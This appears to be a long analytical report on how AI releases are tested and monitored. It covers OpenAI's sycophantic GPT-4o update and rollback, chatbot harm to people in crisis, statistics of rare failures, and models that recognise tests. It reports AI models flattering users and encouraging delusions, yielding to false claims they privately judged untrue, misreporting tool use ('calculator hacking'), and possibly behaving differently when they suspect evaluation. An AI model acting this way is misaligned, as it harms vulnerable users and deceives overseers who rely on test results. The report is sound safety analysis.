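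The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers they liked. If people click on flattery during training, they will probably click on it during the test too. OpenAI could therefore learn from a good result that training had worked, but very little about whether it had trained the model to do the right thing.

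No test in the release process measured sycophancy directly, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, but had not added either to its launch checks. A direct test of sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

The remaining check was the "vibe check" by experienced testers, and accounts of it differ. OpenAI says that some testers felt the model was slightly off but worried more about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too keen to prolong conversations and too lavish in its praise. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.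 If they are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch.

Decision-makers gave good results from users more weight than the unease of a few testers. OpenAI has called this the wrong decision. There was some reason for it, because testers' impressions are subjective and a company that acted on all of them would release very little. But the testers were the only people judging the quality that had gone wrong, so the number of favourable results on other measures should have counted for less.

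### From rollout to rollback

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the rollout. |
| Friday 25 April | It finished the rollout. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced better "intelligence and personality", and users soon began to complain. |
| Saturday 26 April | Staff monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals. |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). |
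| Monday 28 April | It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman wrote that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it later that day, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its detailed account. |

OpenAI released the first fix about three days after the rollout began, which was fast compared with the earlier cases. It helped that the fault was conspicuous and that OpenAI's most vocal users, who disliked being told they were geniuses, complained in public. But OpenAI had expanded the rollout from the first users to all of them in about a day, which was too quick to limit the damage.

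Staff could edit the system prompt in minutes, but the change was only partly effective because, as OpenAI later acknowledged, a system prompt influences a model's answers less than training does. The rollback took longer because engineers had to keep the service stable while they replaced the model.

OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early, in an "alpha" phase. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. The company admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

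### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI had gone back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the version that people were mocking, but returned hundreds of millions of users to one that was still sycophantic, though less so.

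A larger improvement came in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. To train GPT-5, OpenAI scored its answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of test conversations and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less prevalent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less prevalent among paying users.

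These reductions are large, and the second pair of figures comes from real conversations. But the sycophancy score is itself a proxy, and OpenAI does not specify in the card's section on sycophancy whether it measured the improvement with a grader independent of the one used in training.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed GPT-4o. After they protested, OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. It then made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and announced that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the announcement and complains that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it had not before.

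In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A rise in daily users could come from a more useful product, but HH had also done well on that measure.

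OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had liked. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The company did not present the retirement as a safety measure, and it kept the model available to outside developers.

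### Evidence about people in crisis

OpenAI had seen signs of a more serious problem before the April update. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress.

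Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, also report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The chatbot had told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. These reports establish that people came to serious harm while ChatGPT was encouraging their delusions or despair, but not how many of them would have had a crisis anyway, or how many other cases never reached a journalist.

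One of the dead was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family and, in its final messages, gave him practical instructions. His parents allege in a lawsuit that it acted as his "suicide coach". Seven more suits followed in November 2025, and PolitiFact described the litigation as ongoing. Raine's conversations about suicide began before OpenAI released HH, so that update cannot fully explain what happened to him.

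OpenAI has also estimated how many users show signs of distress. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, it gave these shares of the people active in a given week:

- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

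With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million, though the groups overlap. These figures cover all ChatGPT users, regardless of what caused their distress, and some people turn to a chatbot because they are already ill, so the figures do not measure how many people GPT-4o harmed.

The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. If 0.07% of users have symptoms of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will produce more false alarms than correct flags. But mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

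There is better evidence about how the models behaved. Clinicians compared answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. The newer model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers where users showed signs of serious mental illness, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. OpenAI organised the comparison itself, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but the differences are large and all favour the newer model.

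Replacing GPT-4o did not immediately solve the problem either. In an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the updated version. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so ordinary failure rates were much lower. Still, the company was finding and fixing serious weaknesses six months after it had rolled back HH.

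### What tests of newer models show

Sycophancy is much less obvious in the models of 2026, at least in short exchanges. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four recent models with brief probes, such as pushing back on an answer to see whether the model would retract it. It found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method, and concluded that the probes had become too easy. In a separate sample of ten posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the poster's framing half the time with standard prompting.

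Results are worse in longer conversations. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who was confidently mistaken and met each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. A hundred of the opening questions rested on a factual error and another hundred on a stereotype. *SPINE* counted a "collapse" only when the tested model asserted the user's claim as generally true, not when it made a partial concession.

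| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave way on a fifth of the stereotypes by turn 25, but on none in the first five turns, so a five-turn test would have given it a perfect score. The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not state the correct position even at the start.

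Ignorance played little part in most of the collapses. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and at first kept to that answer, but it agreed with the user at turn 12, even though its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them.

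Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own result, though a human checker agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns. Few real users argue for 25 turns about traffic lights, so the percentages are weak evidence about everyday use. But people in crisis have long, emotional conversations, and OpenAI conceded after the Raine lawsuit that its safeguards could "degrade" in them. The findings are therefore most worrying for these users, who most need a model to maintain its position. Simply making models firmer can also have drawbacks, as in the *FIGS* experiment.

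### Whether bad behaviour can now block a launch

OpenAI has introduced some of the checks it promised. It published sycophancy results for GPT-5, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. Ahead of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it added tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its answers. These tests are closer than a fixed list of questions to the conversations in which people come to harm. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on tests of this kind covering mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

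It is harder to tell whether sycophancy alone would lead OpenAI to stop a release. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) nor its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on sycophancy, although both describe everyday chat models, where flattery matters most. OpenAI may well test for sycophancy without publishing the results, as it apparently did when it made GPT-5 warmer, but outsiders cannot check whether a model meets a limit that the company has not disclosed.

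The launch of GPT-5.3 Instant shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting test results. On difficult self-harm prompts, the share of acceptable answers fell from 92.3% for the previous model to 89.5%, and in the simulated conversations it fell from 92.0% to 91.1%. OpenAI released the model anyway. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm answers during online trials, and that it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

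As in April 2025, OpenAI launched a model after encouraging results from real users outweighed a worrying result from another test. But this time staff had checked the online trials for harmful answers, whereas in April 2025 they had relied on whether people liked the model. The declines were also small, and the model's score for emotional reliance improved. The decision may have been correct, but the card gives no indication of how much worse the self-harm results would have had to be to block the launch.

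## Why short testing misses severe failures

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult self-harm prompts, about one answer in ten was unacceptable. A few dozen prompts will usually reveal a fault that common, but many severe failures are much rarer. A company can test carefully for one of these, see nothing wrong, and still release a model that fails that way thousands of times a day.

### What a clean result proves

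Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and testers run n independent conversations with it. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. As p rises, a clean result becomes less likely. Its probability falls to 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

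p ≈ 3/n

If testers see no failures in n tests, they can treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate, because a higher rate would have given them less than a 5% chance of seeing none. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A company that sees no failures in 100,000 test conversations can therefore put the failure rate below about 0.003%. If people have 100 million conversations with the model each day, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures a day.

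| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed per day among 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.96% | 960,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 140,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The two smallest numbers in the table are the sizes of real safety tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of harmful prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. StrongREJECT has 313, so testers using it would have a 73% chance of never seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. They would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. For failures that occur once in 100 attempts, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large.

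Readers of a company's safety report often cannot calculate the bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report results at or near zero. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times each. If a developer reports 0% without saying how many tests it ran or how it rounded the result, readers cannot be sure that there were no failures.

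### Why real tests are weaker still

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and typical of real use. But test prompts are often similar, so a model that handles one will probably handle others like it, and the later prompts add little information. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recalculated the uncertainty of results on two popular tests to account for groups of related questions. The standard error, a measure of how far a result may be off by chance, could be more than three times as large as the usual calculation gave.

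Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent tests, so tripling the standard error makes a test about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. By this rough conversion, 100,000 related conversations would give about as much information as 11,000 independent ones, and finding no failures in them would be consistent with up to 27,000 failures a day instead of 3,000.

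Models also answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each harmful prompt 20 times on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded whether the model usually refused. A single run differed from that usual result for about 7.5% of the prompts.

The effect of using test prompts that are unlike ordinary use is harder to judge. Developers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures. A clean result on these is better evidence of safety than a clean result on the same number of ordinary conversations, at least for the kinds of failure the developers had in mind. But it does little to help estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use, or to find failures that the prompts do not provoke.

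### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Testers can learn more from a small test if they measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the "elicitation probability", the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour on a single attempt. A prompt that obtains dangerous instructions once in 500 attempts will almost always look safe to someone who tries it once.

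Much of the danger after release comes from the worst prompts, and a larger number of prompts will usually include a worse one. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that this growth follows a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, which is roughly the worst to expect among n prompts. For large n,

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. The left side measures how far the worst prompt is from certain success, and is zero when the probability is 1. Taking logarithms again turns the curve into a straight line. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, then extended it to larger numbers of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a line of this kind.

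As a made-up example, suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts works once in 1,000 attempts, so −ln Q is about 6.9. If k is 0.5, using 100 times as many prompts divides −ln Q by 10, to 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%. So even if no prompt had produced dangerous instructions during the test, the developer could predict that the worst of 100,000 similar prompts would produce them about half the time.

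Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones.

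The researchers also calculated the chance of at least one failure when people try each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is one prompt's elicitation probability. This total can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is 63%.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword because computing it takes little compute, but a real attacker could use many different answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

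The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test contained. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million conversations would require extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. The forecasts also relied on the assumption that prompts after release would resemble those in the test, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

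### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can test the next one on real user requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next answer, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate their predictions had been. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

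When the real rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time for types of disallowed content, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Across all types of misbehaviour, the method was right 84% of the time.

It was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many did stay the same. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

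Replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, but at 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times daily. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which might help if developers know which conversations are risky.

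Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Bing's "Sydney" and long conversations

Some failures are common, but only under conditions that the tests did not reproduce. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. Within days, people were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In a conversation of about two hours with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it called itself Sydney (its internal code name), said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

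That week, Microsoft explained that the chatbot could become repetitive or answer in the wrong tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it tended to copy the user's tone. The company had expected people to use the chatbot mainly for search, and admitted that it had not fully foreseen that they would use it for entertainment. It soon limited each session to five questions.

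No one has reported serious harm from the episode, and Microsoft could stop most of it by limiting conversations to five questions. That limit is no longer practical because companies now sell chatbots for long personal conversations. The *SPINE* experiment showed that conversation length still matters in newer models.

Testing long conversations properly takes a lot of resources because each answer affects the next, so a conversation can branch in many directions. Even the replay method generates only one new answer per conversation, so it does not show how a user and the new model would influence each other over an hour. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but the estimates were averages across ordinary traffic, where few people argue with a chatbot for two hours.

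### The Epic sepsis model

Test data can also contain clues that will not be available when the system has to make its prediction, a problem engineers call leakage. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that was supposed to warn doctors about sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In Epic's own tests, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it between 76% and 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

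In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It scored patients with sepsis above patients without it only 63% of the time. At the alert setting they studied, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis both set off an alert and had not already received timely antibiotics, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

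One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors order them when they already suspect an infection, so the model was partly predicting sepsis from the doctors' own suspicions. In a later Michigan study, which Kamran and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common early test.

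Neither study counted deaths caused by the model, and doctors were still looking for sepsis themselves. Epic objected that hospitals needed to adjust the model to their own patients, and in 2022 it released a revised version that relied less on antibiotic orders. More testing on the same kind of records would not have exposed the problem, because every patient's record contained the same clue. To find it, the researchers had to ask what a doctor would have known when the model made each prediction.

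### Failures that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and no existing test checked for it. Williams and colleagues showed that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before the release. They ran the audit after the fact, on one fairly common behaviour, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence that such audits can find new kinds of failure.

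Bajaj distinguishes failures that a company could have caught by adding a check from failures that none of its available data could reveal. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare retroactively. The airline could have added a check that compared the chatbot's answers with its policy, but it had not. By contrast, an error in TRL, a widely used training library, made it miscalculate the corrections to a model while the model's training scores improved normally. A contributor found the error only by comparing the code with another developer's published specification.

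More measures help only if they can detect the fault. Bajaj describes a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five periods while the variety of its answers fell by a factor of 6.5. A team tracking only accuracy would have missed that drop. Similarly, no test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy in April 2025.

### Faults that appear only in combination

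The GPT-4o update also combined changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of changes grows. Ten changes can form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of one or more, and twenty can form more than a million combinations. Developers do test the final combination, but this does not help if their tests cannot detect the fault.

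Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that the finished product contains more than the model. It may include other models, search tools, databases and software that passes information between them. Williams and colleagues found evidence that these other components matter when they investigated their 21-fold error. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, so neither the model nor the users' requests had changed. The rates still differed from those in the real product because the simulation's software and tools worked slightly differently. Without that mismatch, their largest error for any type of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

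A model's surroundings also keep changing after launch. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the system prompt and shifts in what users asked for may each explain some of this variation. The product may therefore behave differently a month after a pre-launch test, even if nobody has retrained the model.

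### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it which ones came from tests. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from conventional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations contained far fewer such clues, and the model labelled them as tests at close to the same rate as real conversations.

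Recognising a test when asked does not show that a model thinks about it while working, but newer models often do consider the possibility unprompted. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that AI systems were becoming harder to oversee. In one of its tests before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

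In the worst case, a model would never misbehave when it suspected a test, and only the other 4% of runs would show how it behaves in use. A clean result from 100,000 runs would then be no stronger evidence than one from 4,000. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.003% to 0.075%, or up to 75,000 failures a day among 100 million daily conversations.

The real effect is probably smaller, since a model can suspect it is in a test and still act the same way. Anthropic has tried to measure whether this suspicion affects what its models do, using tools that read their internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic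 gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers need that information to know how far to adjust the test results.

### Reports of shorter testing

Two newspaper investigations suggest that OpenAI has sharply reduced the time it allows for safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had felt pressure to rush tests of the original GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The company fitted the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. The newspaper's account relied on three unnamed people. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said the tests were complete but acknowledged that the schedule had been tight.

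In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week to test o3. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and one of them said they had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the process, most of whom it didn't name. OpenAI responded that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

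Unnamed sources may have grievances, and readers cannot check their claims. But the two accounts appeared nine months apart and agree with each other, and OpenAI mainly disputed that the testing had suffered, not that it had become faster. The company also has a point about automation, since with enough computers it can replay 100,000 conversations quickly, and taking six months to do so would add nothing.

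Competition gives companies a strong reason to shorten tests, as Vadlamani and colleagues argue, since a company that tests for longer risks losing customers to a rival. It is less clear whether tests have become shorter in 2026, because public reports more often cover who tested a model than how long the testing took. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Only US vetting organisations had access to it. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the time of its release that month, and later tested Mythos 5.2 before launch.

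### What more time buys

Extra time is most useful when testers have to explore a system and learn from what they find. Suppose that expert testers take 60 days on average to discover a particular danger, with the same chance each day. The probability that they miss it in t days is e^(−t/60), which is 89% for a week of testing and 5% for 180 days. The GPT-4 tester's account of dangers that emerged after two months suggests that such delays are realistic, though it is only one person's recollection.

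As safeguards improve, testers may need longer to find the remaining weaknesses. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, reports that AISI's experts took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general method of getting around a model's safety rules) in an older model and several hours in a newer one, about a 40-fold increase. An hour-long test that exposed the older model's weakness might have made the newer one look secure, even though AISI found ways to bypass every system it tested.

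For automated tests, more time mainly means more attempts. Under the rule of three, ten times as many clean tests lower the upper bound on the failure rate only by a factor of ten. A company that runs 100,000 tests a week could run 2.6 million in six months, but a clean result would still be consistent with up to about 115 failures a day in 100 million daily conversations.

Running a test for longer helps little if the test cannot detect the fault. Epic's model would have kept scoring well on records that contained doctors' orders, and testers could have held short conversations with Bing for a year without seeing the Sydney persona. A model that can distinguish a test from real use in the first week will probably still be able to in the sixth month. Developers need different tests for these problems, such as replaying conversations or using data from another hospital. Other effects, such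 as a user's growing emotional reliance on a chatbot, may take months of real use to develop. A staged rollout lets developers look for them while the system has few users.

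## How fast feedback limits harm

Tests before release miss some failures, so the damage also depends on how quickly a company notices and stops them. OpenAI released its first fix for the sycophantic GPT-4o update after about three days, whereas Robodebt ran for over four years. Companies can shorten the delay with better reporting, smaller first releases, automatic alarms and quick ways to undo a change. These measures act on different parts of the delay, so a company can do one well and still cause a lot of harm.

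### From the first harm to the fix

A feedback loop has several steps, and each can hold up the rest.

| Step | What commonly delays it |
|---|---|
| A harm occurs | The effect may build up slowly, as emotional reliance does. |
| Someone reports it, or a monitor flags it | Victims may not know that an AI system was involved, or where to complain. |
| A person recognises a fault in the system | The report sits among thousands of others, or looks like one user's mistake. |
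| Someone with authority decides to act | The evidence is disputed, or the feature is popular. |
| Engineers release a fix | Changing a standing instruction takes minutes, but retraining a model can take weeks. |
| Staff turn the failure into a test | The team moves on, or nobody kept the records needed to reproduce the failure. |

AI companies automate much of the flagging. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of checks. Fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs while the user waits. Slower, more thorough classifiers recheck whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for failures that the real-time checks missed.

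Each layer also produces alerts that a person has to check. Suppose a monitor screens 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which is about 10,000 conversations. At two minutes per alert, finding the 90 real cases takes about 336 hours of review a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. The company can make the monitor less sensitive to reduce this work, but the monitor will then miss more harmful conversations.

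Monitors also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Companies probably depend on human reports even more for the failures that matter most, because harm to a person often leaves no clear trace in a company's own data, as some technical faults do. The evidence may also be scattered, because the developer, the cloud provider and the business that built the final product each see only part of what happened.

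Established high-risk industries also collect reports of near misses, events that could have hurt someone but did not. These are the only reports that can start the feedback loop before anyone is harmed, but AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them.

### How much harm occurs before a fix

A rough model helps to show which delays matter. It is this report's own arithmetic, with invented numbers.

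If victims report each harm independently with probability q, the nth harm is the first one reported with probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹q, and the average value of n is 1/q. If they report one harm in 100, then on average 100 harms will have occurred by the time the company receives its first report.

The harm then continues for a response time of L days. Let N be the total number of uses of the service each day, f the share of those uses that involve the new version, and r the number of harms per use of that version. The new version causes r·f·N harms a day, so the expected total is

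H ≈ 1/q + r·f·N·L

Take q = 1%, r = 1 in 100,000, N = 10 million and L = 2.

| | Full release | 1% rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per day | 100 | 1 |
| Harms up to the first report | 100 | 100 |
| Days until the first report | 1 | 100 |
| Harms during the two-day response | 200 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 102 |

The small rollout nearly eliminates the harm during the response, but it doesn't reduce the harm before the first report. 100 people still suffer, over 100 days instead of one. Better reporting would reduce this early harm. If victims or monitors report 10% of harms, about 10 occur before the company hears of one, and the totals fall to 210 for the full release and 12 for the small one.

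Few companies would keep a product at 1% for 100 days. If this company waits a week and then releases the new version to everybody, it should expect seven harms in that week but only 0.07 reports. The chance of receiving no reports is about 93%, so a week without reports is very weak evidence that the version is safe. If the company learned of half the harms, it would expect 3.5 reports, and the chance of receiving none would be 3%.

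The model underestimates harm in some ways. Companies seldom act on one complaint, and if staff need ten similar ones before they recognise a pattern, about 1,000 harms will occur first. There is also a 5% chance that 300 harms will occur without any being reported. And q may be lowest for some of the worst harms, because people who have died cannot complain and people whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may not realise they have been harmed.

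### When the harm is growing

The model assumes that a fault does the same amount of harm each day. Some faults spread, because users copy one another or attackers share a method that works. If the harm starts at one unit a day and doubles daily, the total after d days is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵈ⁻¹ = 2ᵈ − 1

If a service causes one unit of harm on the first day and the daily harm then doubles, the total is 7 units after three days and 1,023 after ten. Each day adds slightly more than all the previous days together, so stopping the harm after nine days instead of ten roughly halves the total. When harm grows this fast, a crude fix today can be better than a careful one next week. Harm can't keep doubling for long, since the service eventually runs out of users or victims, but a company can't count on that happening early.

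### How long a staged rollout should last

Engineers typically widen a staged rollout in steps, such as 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of traffic. The same model gives a rough guide to how long each step should last. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of at least one report requires about three expected reports, which takes

T = 3/(q·r·f·N)

days. With the numbers above, T is 300 days at a 1% rollout, 30 days at 10% and three days at full release. If the company learns of half of all harms, it needs only six days at 1%.

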